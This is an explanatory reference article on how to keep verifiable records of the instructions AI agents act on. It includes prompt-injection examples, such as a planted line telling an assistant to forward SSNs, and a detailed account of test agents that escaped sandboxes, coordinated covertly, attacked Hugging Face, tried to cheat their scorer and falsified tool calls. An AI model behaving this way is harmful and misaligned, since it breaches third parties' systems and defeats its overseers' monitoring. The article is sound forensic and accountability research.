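# Verifiable records of the instructions an AI agent acted on

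## What a record of an agent's instructions has to show

An AI agent is a language model that runs inside a software loop. The software sends the model text, the model responds with a request (to search a database, run a command or send an email, for example), and the software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle internal paperwork. When an agent does damage, the people affected want to know what instructions it had, who gave them, which of them led to the damage, and whether they can trust the log that records this. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, usually keeps that log and may be one of the parties at fault.

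Work on such records grew out of software engineering. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, traces it partly to a web standard for describing where data came from and to OpenTelemetry, a toolkit for following a request across many servers. In those systems, the instructions were code that somebody had written and installed beforehand, but an agent takes instructions in ordinary language, and they can appear in anything it reads.

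### How instructions reach the model

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before the model runs, Codex builds a list of items, each with one of four roles (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority). The list holds standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the agent's permissions, text from configuration files and the agent's working folder. The user's request comes last. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Codex executes the call, appends the call and its output to the list, and sends the whole list back to the model. A single request can take hundreds of these rounds.

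Everything the model receives before a given step is its context for that step. Instructions can enter it from six directions:

- developers: the company that trained the model may add a system message, and the company that built the agent software supplies standing instructions and tool descriptions
- the operator, who adds house rules and permissions
- the user, who types the request
- retrieved text, such as web pages, emails, tickets, database records and the output of tools
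- stored memory, which can carry a sentence from one session into a task weeks later
- other agents, which hand over tasks or return results.

Check Point, a security company that sells protection for agents, gives the example of a support agent that looks up a customer and sends an email. That email may depend on a months-old system prompt, the user's request, an inbound ticket, a retrieved policy, a stored memory and an earlier tool's output, each of which may be harmless by itself.

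Some of these sources have more authority than others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks its own fixed rules first, followed by system messages, developer messages and user messages. "Developer" here means a customer building on OpenAI's models, who may make the agent software, operate it or both. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some, as when a programmer asks a coding assistant for a new feature and expects it to follow the project's README file.

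The role labels fall well short of instruction provenance, meaning a record of who supplied each instruction, when and by what route. The application sets the label, whoever wrote the text. OpenAI describes the user role as partly a "catch-all" for data, and lets customers submit "assistant" messages that no model generated. Codex labels its note about the working folder "user". In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity whose last line asks the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward any matches to a stranger. A log would attribute the entire message to the user, who sent it but did not write that line.

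The last line of the article is a prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads. It works if the agent treats the text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the problem persists. Programmers can make a database keep commands and data apart, so that it never runs data as a command. But a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates commands from data. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after "confused deputy", the older security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges.

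Training can make a model follow the official ranking of instructions more often, but not always. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a small model trained on conversations with conflicting instructions. The model's score on conflicts between developer and user rose from 0.83 to 0.95, while its score on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 0.86. Because models sometimes depart from the ranking, an investigator cannot infer from it which instruction a model followed on a particular day.

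### The support ticket

Suppose an employee types one sentence asking a company's support agent to summarise a ticket. The software sends the model its standing instructions, the list of tools and the employee's request. The model calls a tool to read the ticket, which contains a planted instruction to send a customer file to an outside address. The model then calls one tool to fetch the file and another to email it, and writes the employee a summary that may mention neither action.

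Five parties might be responsible. The ticket author planted the line, if the person named on the ticket wrote it. The employee started the task and may have clicked through an approval. The operator let a ticket-summarising agent fetch customer files and write to strangers. The agent developer built software that put a stranger's text into the context, perhaps without marking it as untrusted, and let the email go out unchecked. The model developer trained a model that followed the planted instruction. Each can blame the others, and each dispute depends on different facts. For example, the employee needs proof of the exact request, while the agent developer may need proof that the operator switched off a safeguard.

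Attacks of this kind work on commercial products. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes flaws that Capsule Security found in agent platforms from Microsoft and Salesforce. Text entered in public forms could make the agents leak company data. Both companies issued patches. Five months later, Poireault (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that other weaknesses in the Salesforce product exposed customer data through prompt injection combined with DNS exfiltration, which smuggles data out inside look-ups of internet domain names. A log of sent emails would not show data stolen this way.

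### Three meanings of "acted on"

Saying that an agent acted on an instruction in a ticket when it sent a file can mean that the instruction was in the agent's context at the time, that the instruction caused the agent to send the file, or that the instruction came from someone entitled to give it. These are often true together, so it is easy to prove one and then claim another without proving it.

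An instruction can be in an agent's context, and come from someone entitled to give it, without having its intended effect. OpenAI gives the example of a mathematics tutor whose developer has told it to help without giving away the answer. The user begs for the answer, and the model supplies it even though the developer's rule is still in its context.

In the support ticket example, an instruction caused an action that its author had no right to request. *We regret to inform you the agent did exactly what you asked* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a subtler case at an imaginary warehouse, where a maintenance contractor may post notices about closed loading docks but has no authority to redirect freight. The contractor posts a notice saying that a bay is unsafe and that the day's shipment should move to an external pickup bay. When an employee asks the logistics assistant to prepare the shipment,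 the assistant finds the notice, unlocks the cage with its own valid access, and moves the goods to where the contractor's crew is waiting.

A valid instruction can also be missing from the model's context when the model acts. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT truncates conversations that have grown too long to process, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. If someone writes "never email anyone outside the company" early in a long conversation, that instruction may have dropped out of the context by the time the agent sends an email, yet still appear in the transcript (the stored sequence of inputs, tool calls and results).

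The warehouse case suggests that entitlement attaches to a particular decision more than to a person or a document. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole method on this. In its example, an agent has to email a contract to Alice, and its context contains a trusted directory entry, an out-of-date memory and an untrusted note. The old address in the memory has no bearing on whether to send the email, but it conflicts with the directory on where to send it. The agent may pick the right address and still be open to influence from the wrong source, which would show only when the directory look-up failed.

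In 450 constructed tasks, one study gave several openly downloadable models the same sentence twice, marked once as trusted and once as untrusted. Changing the marker changed what the model did in 5.4% of cases where the sentence contradicted the correct action and in 1.7% of cases where it supported it. A contradicting sentence reduced the model's support for the correct action, measured in log-odds, by 2.08 when marked trusted and by 1.10 when marked untrusted. The tasks were deliberately awkward and the marker was only a line of text, so these figures do not estimate how often working agents go wrong. They do show that a text labelled as untrusted keeps much of its influence.

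Human readers also had trouble judging entitlement. When three outside annotators applied the written rules to 300 of these decisions, they agreed on the exact label about 67% of the time, and on the simpler question of whether a text was an unauthorised competitor about 85% of the time. A court or an insurer should expect similar disagreements over the ticket. A transcript alone can't settle them, because the answer depends on the contracts, access rights and company policies that applied on the day, so some newer systems have users sign a mandate, a statement of what they authorised.

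Presence is the easiest of the three to record, because the software can save the exact context at each step. Cause is harder. Check Point suggests that security teams ask, among other things, where each piece of context came from, how fresh it is and which decision it influenced. Software can record origin and date as the text arrives, but it can't record influence this way. Investigators have to test for influence, usually by changing the text and running the agent again. They can't simply rely on the model's written reasoning, because it does not always match how the model reached its action (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*).

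### Integrity, completeness and independence

A log that seems to contain all this information may still have been altered, or be incomplete or one-sided. A record has integrity if it has not changed since the software wrote it. The basic tool for checking this is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a common method, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a quite different one, and a sound method makes it impractical to find two inputs with the same hash. An investigator who notes a transcript's hash can recompute it later to check whether the transcript has changed. This check is worth little if the hash is stored next to the transcript, because whoever edits the transcript can also replace the hash.

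A digital signature identifies who signed a record, or at least which key they used. The signer's software computes a code from the record and a secret key, and the signer publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the code. If the record changes at all, the check fails. A successful check proves that a holder of the secret key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true or complete.

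*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades integrity on four levels: no protection; append-only storage, where nobody can delete or reorder entries; hash chains, which link entries so that altering one breaks the links after it; and signatures. Logs at the top two levels are tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect later changes, though nothing prevents them. According to the paper, a third party can verify a log at the highest level without relying on the system that produced it. This verification can expose changes made by an intruder, but not those made by an operator with the signing key, who can rewrite the log, rebuild the chain and sign it again. Only an outsider who already has a copy or a hash of the original can detect the operator's changes.

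Completeness means that every relevant event is recorded in enough detail to be useful. A log may record that the agent queried a database but omit the query. Nian and colleagues also describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the final email, nobody can tell whether the agent complied from the start or found a way around the rules. They argue that checking a log against a rule can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the question is undecidable. If the log's format lacks a field that the rule depends on, the result is undecidable however many events the log contains. For example, if the support company forbids its agent to release files at the request of anyone outside the company, a log that includes every email but has no field for the source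 of each text in the context cannot show whether the agent broke that rule.

Gaps in a log are hard to recognise. If the log of the ticket case contains no approval, perhaps nobody approved the email, or perhaps the approval screen did not write to the log. Nian and colleagues admit that their measure of coverage cannot distinguish events that did not occur from events that were not recorded. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open.

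Another party controls some of the missing material, so even an operator who saves every byte cannot read everything the model received. OpenAI may insert system messages that its business customers never see. According to Bolin, Codex receives the model's reasoning as a readable summary with an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Bolin also says that when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list that includes another encrypted item.

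That raises the question of independence, meaning how separate the record's writer is from the parties in dispute. The ticket case has hardly any independence, because the operator's software writes the transcript, the model developer's servers handle the requests, and the ticket system that might identify the author also belongs to the operator. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of what their internal investigations find. Even an honestly kept record may not identify who was responsible. Kaplan concedes that there may be no trace of who wrote a poisoned entry, even when it is clear how the entry got into the context.

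### Debugging logs and evidence

Most agent logs are kept for other purposes, such as detecting attacks and fixing bugs. David C advises operators to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool use, which is sound advice for catching an attack under way. An engineer who reads such a log works for its owner and has no reason to doubt it. The engineer can sample one request in ten, shorten long fields and overwrite old entries without losing anything that matters for fixing bugs. But a customer whose file an agent sent to a stranger cannot accept those gaps or take the log on trust, because its owner may be the defendant.

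*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines the stricter kind of record as a chronological, tamper-evident ledger from which an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. The ledger covers a model's training, deployment and monitoring, but not the tool calls of a running agent. Only two of the agent-auditing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

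The time needed to keep records does not explain this. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a software gate that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Each entry records the tool, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision. It also identifies the component that made the call and its session, but not the full chain of people and agents behind the call. For the support ticket, such an entry would be strong evidence that the agent sent the file, but much weaker evidence about whose instruction it was following.

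## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an agent exploits software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. But the agents left each other messages in an internal store of software packages and got onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face as part of a search for ways to cheat on their tasks.

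Hugging Face caught the intrusion and locked the agents out on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an attack that AI agents had run from start to finish, but the company did not know which model powered them. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and three outside researchers published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack.

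Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. It is harder to establish what instructions the agents had, which of those instructions they followed, and how far outsiders can trust the records.

### Two sets of records

Hugging Face worked largely from logs it had not written. The agents had taken over a sandbox that an unrelated customer had rented from a cloud company, and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the sandbox's logs and matched them with its own platform's logs. The resulting summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July (all times here are UTC).

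These logs are good evidence of what the agents did to Hugging Face, and OpenAI took no part in collecting them. But 17,600 is only the number of actions that Hugging Face could recover, and the summary has no estimate of how many it missed. The agents also had administrator rights on the rented sandbox, so they could have altered its logs before Hugging Face copied them. Matching the two sets of logs would expose some such changes, but only for actions that reached Hugging Face's platform. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that some data may have left even if the reviewed logs contain no bulk extraction.

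The outside researchers had material that Hugging Face lacked. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning text, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers could use these to tell which model ran each agent, what task it had started with and what it had read from other agents. They had less information about what happened on Hugging Face's side, and relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack.

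The two sets of records led to different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face could not see the agents' reasoning and inferred that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the program that graded them (the scorer) worked, so that they could trick it. Their AI analysts tagged the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 were looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. The analysts judged that about 60 were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or attempts. The researchers had no time to check these tags closely, and say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI had the same transcripts but still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions.

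### Who ran the agents

On 16 July, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model or one that anybody can download. Its logs contained clues, but interpreting them required a second company's records.

On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems led its staff to an ExploitGym run. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its response to the attack, and told OpenAI that its investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out it was responsible by making the request to replace the credentials.

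So the attribution depended on matching details in two companies' records, and on OpenAI making contact. The transcripts later supplied the remaining details. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

In the support ticket example, the model developer, the agent developer and the operator could blame one another. Here OpenAI was all three, which removes that kind of dispute but also means that the company with the most to lose kept nearly all the evidence about the agents' instructions.

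### Differences in dates and counts

The accounts give different lengths for the attack because they count from different starting points. Hugging Face's logs cover four and a half days, but skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. For the first two days, before they got in, the agents were active on the rented sandbox. This fits OpenAI's table of events, which dates the first disclosure of internal data by a Hugging Face server to 04:38 on 11 July, a little under two and a half days before the last logged action.

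In OpenAI's table, the agents first ran code on the rented sandbox at 08:30 on 9 July, six hours after the first action Hugging Face logged there. The gap is probably because Hugging Face counted submissions to the sandbox's testing service as well as commands, and agents could make submissions before they had control of the sandbox.

OpenAI puts the first message on the message board at 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues put it at about 23:00. The researchers say the agent that started the board found it could create entries there about seven hours before it used one to ask for help. OpenAI therefore probably gives the time of the first entry, and the researchers the time of the first entry written for others to read.

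The two accounts of the attack itself agree to within minutes. But the researchers say an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, while OpenAI says it found 14, and neither explains the difference.

The totals measure different things, so they cannot be converted into one another. Hugging Face counted actions, each a command or submission on one sandbox, while the researchers counted messages that agents posted for other agents, often about cheating projects that had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's timeline also refers to a single "autonomous AI agent", whereas the researchers found about 700, perhaps because many agents worked through the same sandbox.

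The daily pattern does match. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on 11 July and 3,892 on 12 July. In the transcripts, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but they do not know which one and did not check the ends of those transcripts.

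### Testing the transcripts for gaps

OpenAI decided which transcripts the researchers saw. It first gave them about 80, then about 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers used the message board as a second record of the same events. Every message had an author, so if the transcripts were complete, each message should match a tool call in one of them.

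The researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for each one's author. Fifteen were about the attack, and the researchers found the authors for only three of those. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. After repeating the test on a larger sample, it estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then invited the researchers back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address.

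The larger set also changed the researchers' understanding of "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the board. They had thought it was a stage in some joint project, but it was an agent's name, usually that of a coordinator that had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

They ran the test again with 100 messages from the same week:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact tool call | 93 |
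| Found the agent but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

(These are the figures in their text. The rows of their own detailed table add up to 101, so one of the counts is off by one.)

From this they concluded that agents in the dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because many transcripts had pieces missing.

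By the standard calculation for a sample of 100, 99 hits are compatible with a true share as low as about 94.5%, and 93 hits with a share from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate supports the higher part of that range. The researchers calculated that the agents lost 3–4% of their activity when their containers, the software environments they worked in, reset themselves. A reset wiped the recent part of the transcript and the agent's own memory of it. One agent sent two of the sampled messages during such a lost stretch, and its later reasoning mentioned messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Other transcripts broke off early.

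The test could only find gaps among agents that posted on this board, not those that only read it, and agents that posted more were more likely to be sampled. Agents also exchanged files and messages elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through its package store, which the researchers did not check carefully. They looked for other channels in the transcripts and believe that those carried a small minority of the traffic.

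Even the captured portion was not entirely reliable, because about 7% of the transcripts (at least 96) contained tool calls that the agents had falsified in small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' findings, unless graders and monitors use different logs from the ones OpenAI handed over. The researchers looked for larger or subtler falsification and found none. They concede that a successful case might leave no trace, but argue that if such cases existed, they would have expected to see some moderately ambitious ones too.

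The board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages and fail. They think it unlikely that anyone changed the board in a way that matters, but they cannot rule it out. A hash chain anchored outside OpenAI might have allowed them to.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. This matters for attribution, because an assignment can only have caused an action that came after the agent read it. OpenAI said it could not recover the times within its limits on time and computing. The researchers therefore estimated them. They looked for entries where an agent had seen the time, for example in the output of a command, and assumed that the entries in between were evenly spaced in time. If an agent saw 10:00 and then, sixty entries later,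 10:30, they dated the twentieth entry to 10:10.

To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden times had close neighbours and were easy to estimate. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates matched to within a few minutes. That is accurate enough for a history of the attack, but may not be for deciding which of two messages an agent read first.

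### Which instructions the agents followed

Nearly all, and perhaps all, of the agents in the attack started with an ExploitGym task. According to Wijk and colleagues, the task made clear that the agent should exploit the target program only through one specified flaw, and stated that the agent would fail if it used any other approach. Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

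The permitted method could not work for many tasks. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The restriction was thus in the agents' context and came from the party entitled to impose it. The agents disobeyed it, but it still influenced much of what they did. Within hours of founding the board, they had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they obtained the wrong way. Much of their later work, including most of their interest in Hugging Face, was aimed at getting past this check. OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and passed.

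A second set of instructions came from other agents. The main coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, the AI analysts tagged 25 as acting on a direct assignment or a division of labour.

Some of the reasoning reads like obedience. One agent promised to try an experiment that put its own task at risk, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to delay, and apparently gave in after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. Another agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it. Elsewhere, agents seem to use their peers' behavior as an excuse rather than obey them. One agent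 acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

Wijk and colleagues conclude only that the agents "may have taken" such requests to be instructions. OpenAI lists messages to other models "that caused those models to deviate from their goal" among the causes of the incident. The evidence supports the weaker statement. If the tags are right, three quarters of the agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour had read about it on the board but had no direct assignment. Either an assignment or news of the attack can lead an agent to join, and a transcript does not show which one did.

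Separating them would require removing the message and running the agent again, and OpenAI reports no such test. The outside researchers could not try it on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI did test a change in standing instructions. In preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 when OpenAI gave them the system prompt and software from its commercial products. This suggests that the bare test set-up contributed a good deal. But OpenAI changed the prompt and software together, so their separate effects are unknown, and the result is not evidence about the effect of messages from other agents.

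OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, but it found that some models had also improvised their own channels during training and been rewarded for it. An agent might therefore act on a stranger's request because of habits it learned months earlier, and no record of its context would show this. Wijk and colleagues heard a similar suggestion from an OpenAI researcher but could not investigate it because it fell outside the agreed scope.

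It is much clearer that the board had no authority of its own to instruct the agents. They read it through their tools, and tool output has no such authority under OpenAI's published ranking. One agent noted that the task did not tell the agents to help each other.

It was also hard to know who had sent an assignment, because any agent could post under any name. The researchers could later trace most messages to the agents that wrote them, and found that a name usually belonged to one agent. But the evidence that a particular agent had acted on another's orders could be weak. They believe that the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials was carrying out another agent's assignment. Their evidence is a phrase in its reasoning about needing to report to that agent, and they added the point after leaving OpenAI's offices.

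The agents also could not always tell who had sent a message. On 13 July one of them admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Several agents then began to sign their messages digitally. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. But the only link between a key and a name was the agent's own first claim. At least one agent acted on a signed order, apparently without checking the signature.

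### AI analysts as a source of error

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the researchers had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI for this work.

The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and some of it was wrong. One missed a large amount of data in an early chart, which the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers also found that the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst to describe this did not make clear that it was deceptive. A second said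 the first might have overstated the problem, since the agent had approval from the other agents on the board.

That second answer is wrong about the question under investigation, because it treats permission from other agents as valid. A similar error could also have affected the tags for motive and assignment, which came from the same kind of analyst. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception by the model but say they cannot rule it out.

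They say a careful human with enough time would have made fewer mistakes, but they defend the method because no human team could have covered the material in the time available. They spot-checked what they could and say they are less sure of their conclusions than they would be for a simpler incident.

Hugging Face also relied on AI to analyze the attack. It first tried commercial models, which refused to process the attack commands, and then ran GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model, on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The 16 July disclosure does not give an error rate for the analysis.

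### Scope, redaction and the human decisions

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions and a period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the researchers paraphrased other passages, and it withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they flag.

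They took no payment beyond the free credit, but they admit to feeling pressure not to write a harsh report, which might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions regardless, though a reader has no way to check that the conclusions were unaffected. They also say that OpenAI was forthcoming and supplied more data when they asked. There is some support for this, since the sampling test exposed a large gap and OpenAI then filled most of it.

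The scope left out most of what happened before July. According to OpenAI's account, agents were already leaving each other messages in the package store in May. OpenAI told the researchers that replacing the store on 6 July had erased the earlier messages. But according to its technical report, staff preserved the old system's storage when they took it offline on 5 July, so copies may still exist. The researchers saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

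That earlier period matters in judging how responsible people at OpenAI were. Schneier asks why the authorities are not charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers. A reader of his blog replied that intent would be hard to prove and that the conduct looked more like recklessness. To judge recklessness, a court would need to know what staff knew and when, and agent transcripts would be of limited use for that.

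OpenAI reports one relevant decision, which was to let a test run continue after a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. The public evidence for this account is OpenAI's own report. CrowdStrike, a security company that worked for OpenAI's lawyers, helped to validate key findings, but OpenAI does not say whether these included the decision to let the run continue.

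## A forensic examination of the OpenClaw assistant

The outside researchers in the Hugging Face case depended on transcripts that OpenAI selected. When an agent runs on somebody's own computer, an examiner who has the disk can look for the records directly. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes what such an examiner would find on a machine running OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant.

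OpenClaw runs around the clock on its owner's computer or a rented server. The owner writes to it through Telegram, WhatsApp or another messaging app. It can send emails, manage a calendar, control a web browser, edit files and run shell commands (typed commands to the operating system). A language model, often hosted by an outside company, chooses which tools to call, and OpenClaw carries out the calls. OpenClaw can also run jobs on a schedule and start temporary sub-agents to handle parts of a task. It stores its settings, memories and conversations as ordinary files on the local disk.

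An examiner may find OpenClaw under older names. According to Willison (2026), it was a WhatsApp tool named warelay in late November 2025 and became Clawdbot, Moltbot and then OpenClaw during January 2026.

### How the study isolated traces

Gruber and Hilgert first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. They then set up a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with Debian Linux 13 and saved its state before installing OpenClaw. From that starting point, they performed one action at a time. They installed OpenClaw version 2026.2.2-3, set it up, sent it text and voice messages, and had it add calendar events and start sub-agents. After each action, they took a disk image, an exact copy of everything on the disk.

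The researchers compared images taken just before and just after an action, such as a voice message, to isolate its traces. A program listed every file or folder that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, contents or timestamps between the two images. The researchers filtered out changes that the operating system makes on its own, opened the remaining files and compared the contents with what they had typed.

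This method, differential disk analysis, works well for cataloguing traces because the researchers know what happened. Its main limitation is that it misses anything never written to the disk. Gruber and Hilgert did not examine the computer's working memory or network traffic.

### Five classes of evidence

The study sorts the files into five classes according to the part of the agent they describe.

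| Class | Question for the examiner | Main evidence in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How did the agent arrive at its decision? | Reasoning text and changes of model, both in the transcripts |
| Identity and configuration | What was the agent, and what could it do? | Settings file and its backups, persona files, access keys |
| Knowledge and recall | What did the agent know? | Long-term memory file, daily memory notes, profile of the owner, search index |
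| Communication | Who wrote to the agent, and what could they see? | Messages in the transcripts, attachments, settings for each messaging app |
| Actions and effects | What did the agent do? | Tool calls and results, scheduled jobs and their run histories, list of sub-agents |

The transcripts contribute to all five classes. Each is a text file with one record per line, and each record contains its own identifier and its parent record's. If the owner deletes a conversation, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and drops it from an index, so an examiner can still read it. Gruber and Hilgert describe no hash chain or signature on these files. Anyone who can write to the owner's folder, possibly including the agent, can change them.

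### Tracing one action backwards

Suppose OpenClaw ran a shell command that sent a contract to a stranger. The examiner starts from the effect and goes back through the transcript:

1. The tool result contains the command's output, the time and an error flag. It may also include how long the command ran. It carries the identifier of the tool call that produced it.
2. The tool call with that identifier contains the exact command, including the stranger's address.
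3. The reasoning text next to the call may mention why the model made it. It might refer to a request, a remembered fact or a scheduled task.
4. If it refers to a request, the examiner looks for the user message. OpenClaw stores Telegram messages with a header that gives the sender's display name, handle, account number and the time.

Sometimes there is no such message. If the reasoning text refers to something in memory, the examiner opens the memory files and then searches older transcripts for the tool call that wrote the entry. That call includes the text the agent wrote, so the examiner can then look for the message that led to it. If the action came from a scheduled job, the examiner can use the job's run history to find its definition, and an older transcript may show who asked for the job.

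The examiner has to check several places because the same request can leave different traces. When the researchers asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a line to a file of periodic tasks.

Some of these trails are incomplete. For example, if the owner used a text editor to type the stranger's address into a memory file, no transcript records the edit. Even a complete trail shows only which texts came before the action and which of them the model mentioned, not which one caused it.

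### Four categories of origin

Gruber and Hilgert propose that the examiner then place each action in one of four categories. The user may have directly instructed it, for example by writing "send the contract to this address". The agent may have derived it from an ambiguous instruction, such as "get the contract sorted out today". The agent may have started it without a request. If the examiner can't determine which of these happened, the origin is indeterminate.

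These categories suit a dispute between an owner and a software maker, where the main question is how far the agent exceeded its orders. They are a poor fit for the support ticket from the beginning of this reference. If someone plants a line in an email telling OpenClaw to send the contract away, the owner did not ask for that, and the owner's request may have been clear. Calling it the agent's initiative would hide the role of the person who wrote the line. Gruber and Hilgert discuss hostile web content as a risk but give it no category. An examiner would need to record separately who wrote the instruction.

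Scheduled jobs are also hard to classify. The study treats a job that runs without a preceding user message as a sign of autonomy, but the owner may have asked for that job three weeks earlier. The category depends on how far back the examiner looks, and the study did not test whether two examiners would choose the same category. The annotators in Liao and colleagues' experiment often disagreed on a similar judgement, even with written rules.

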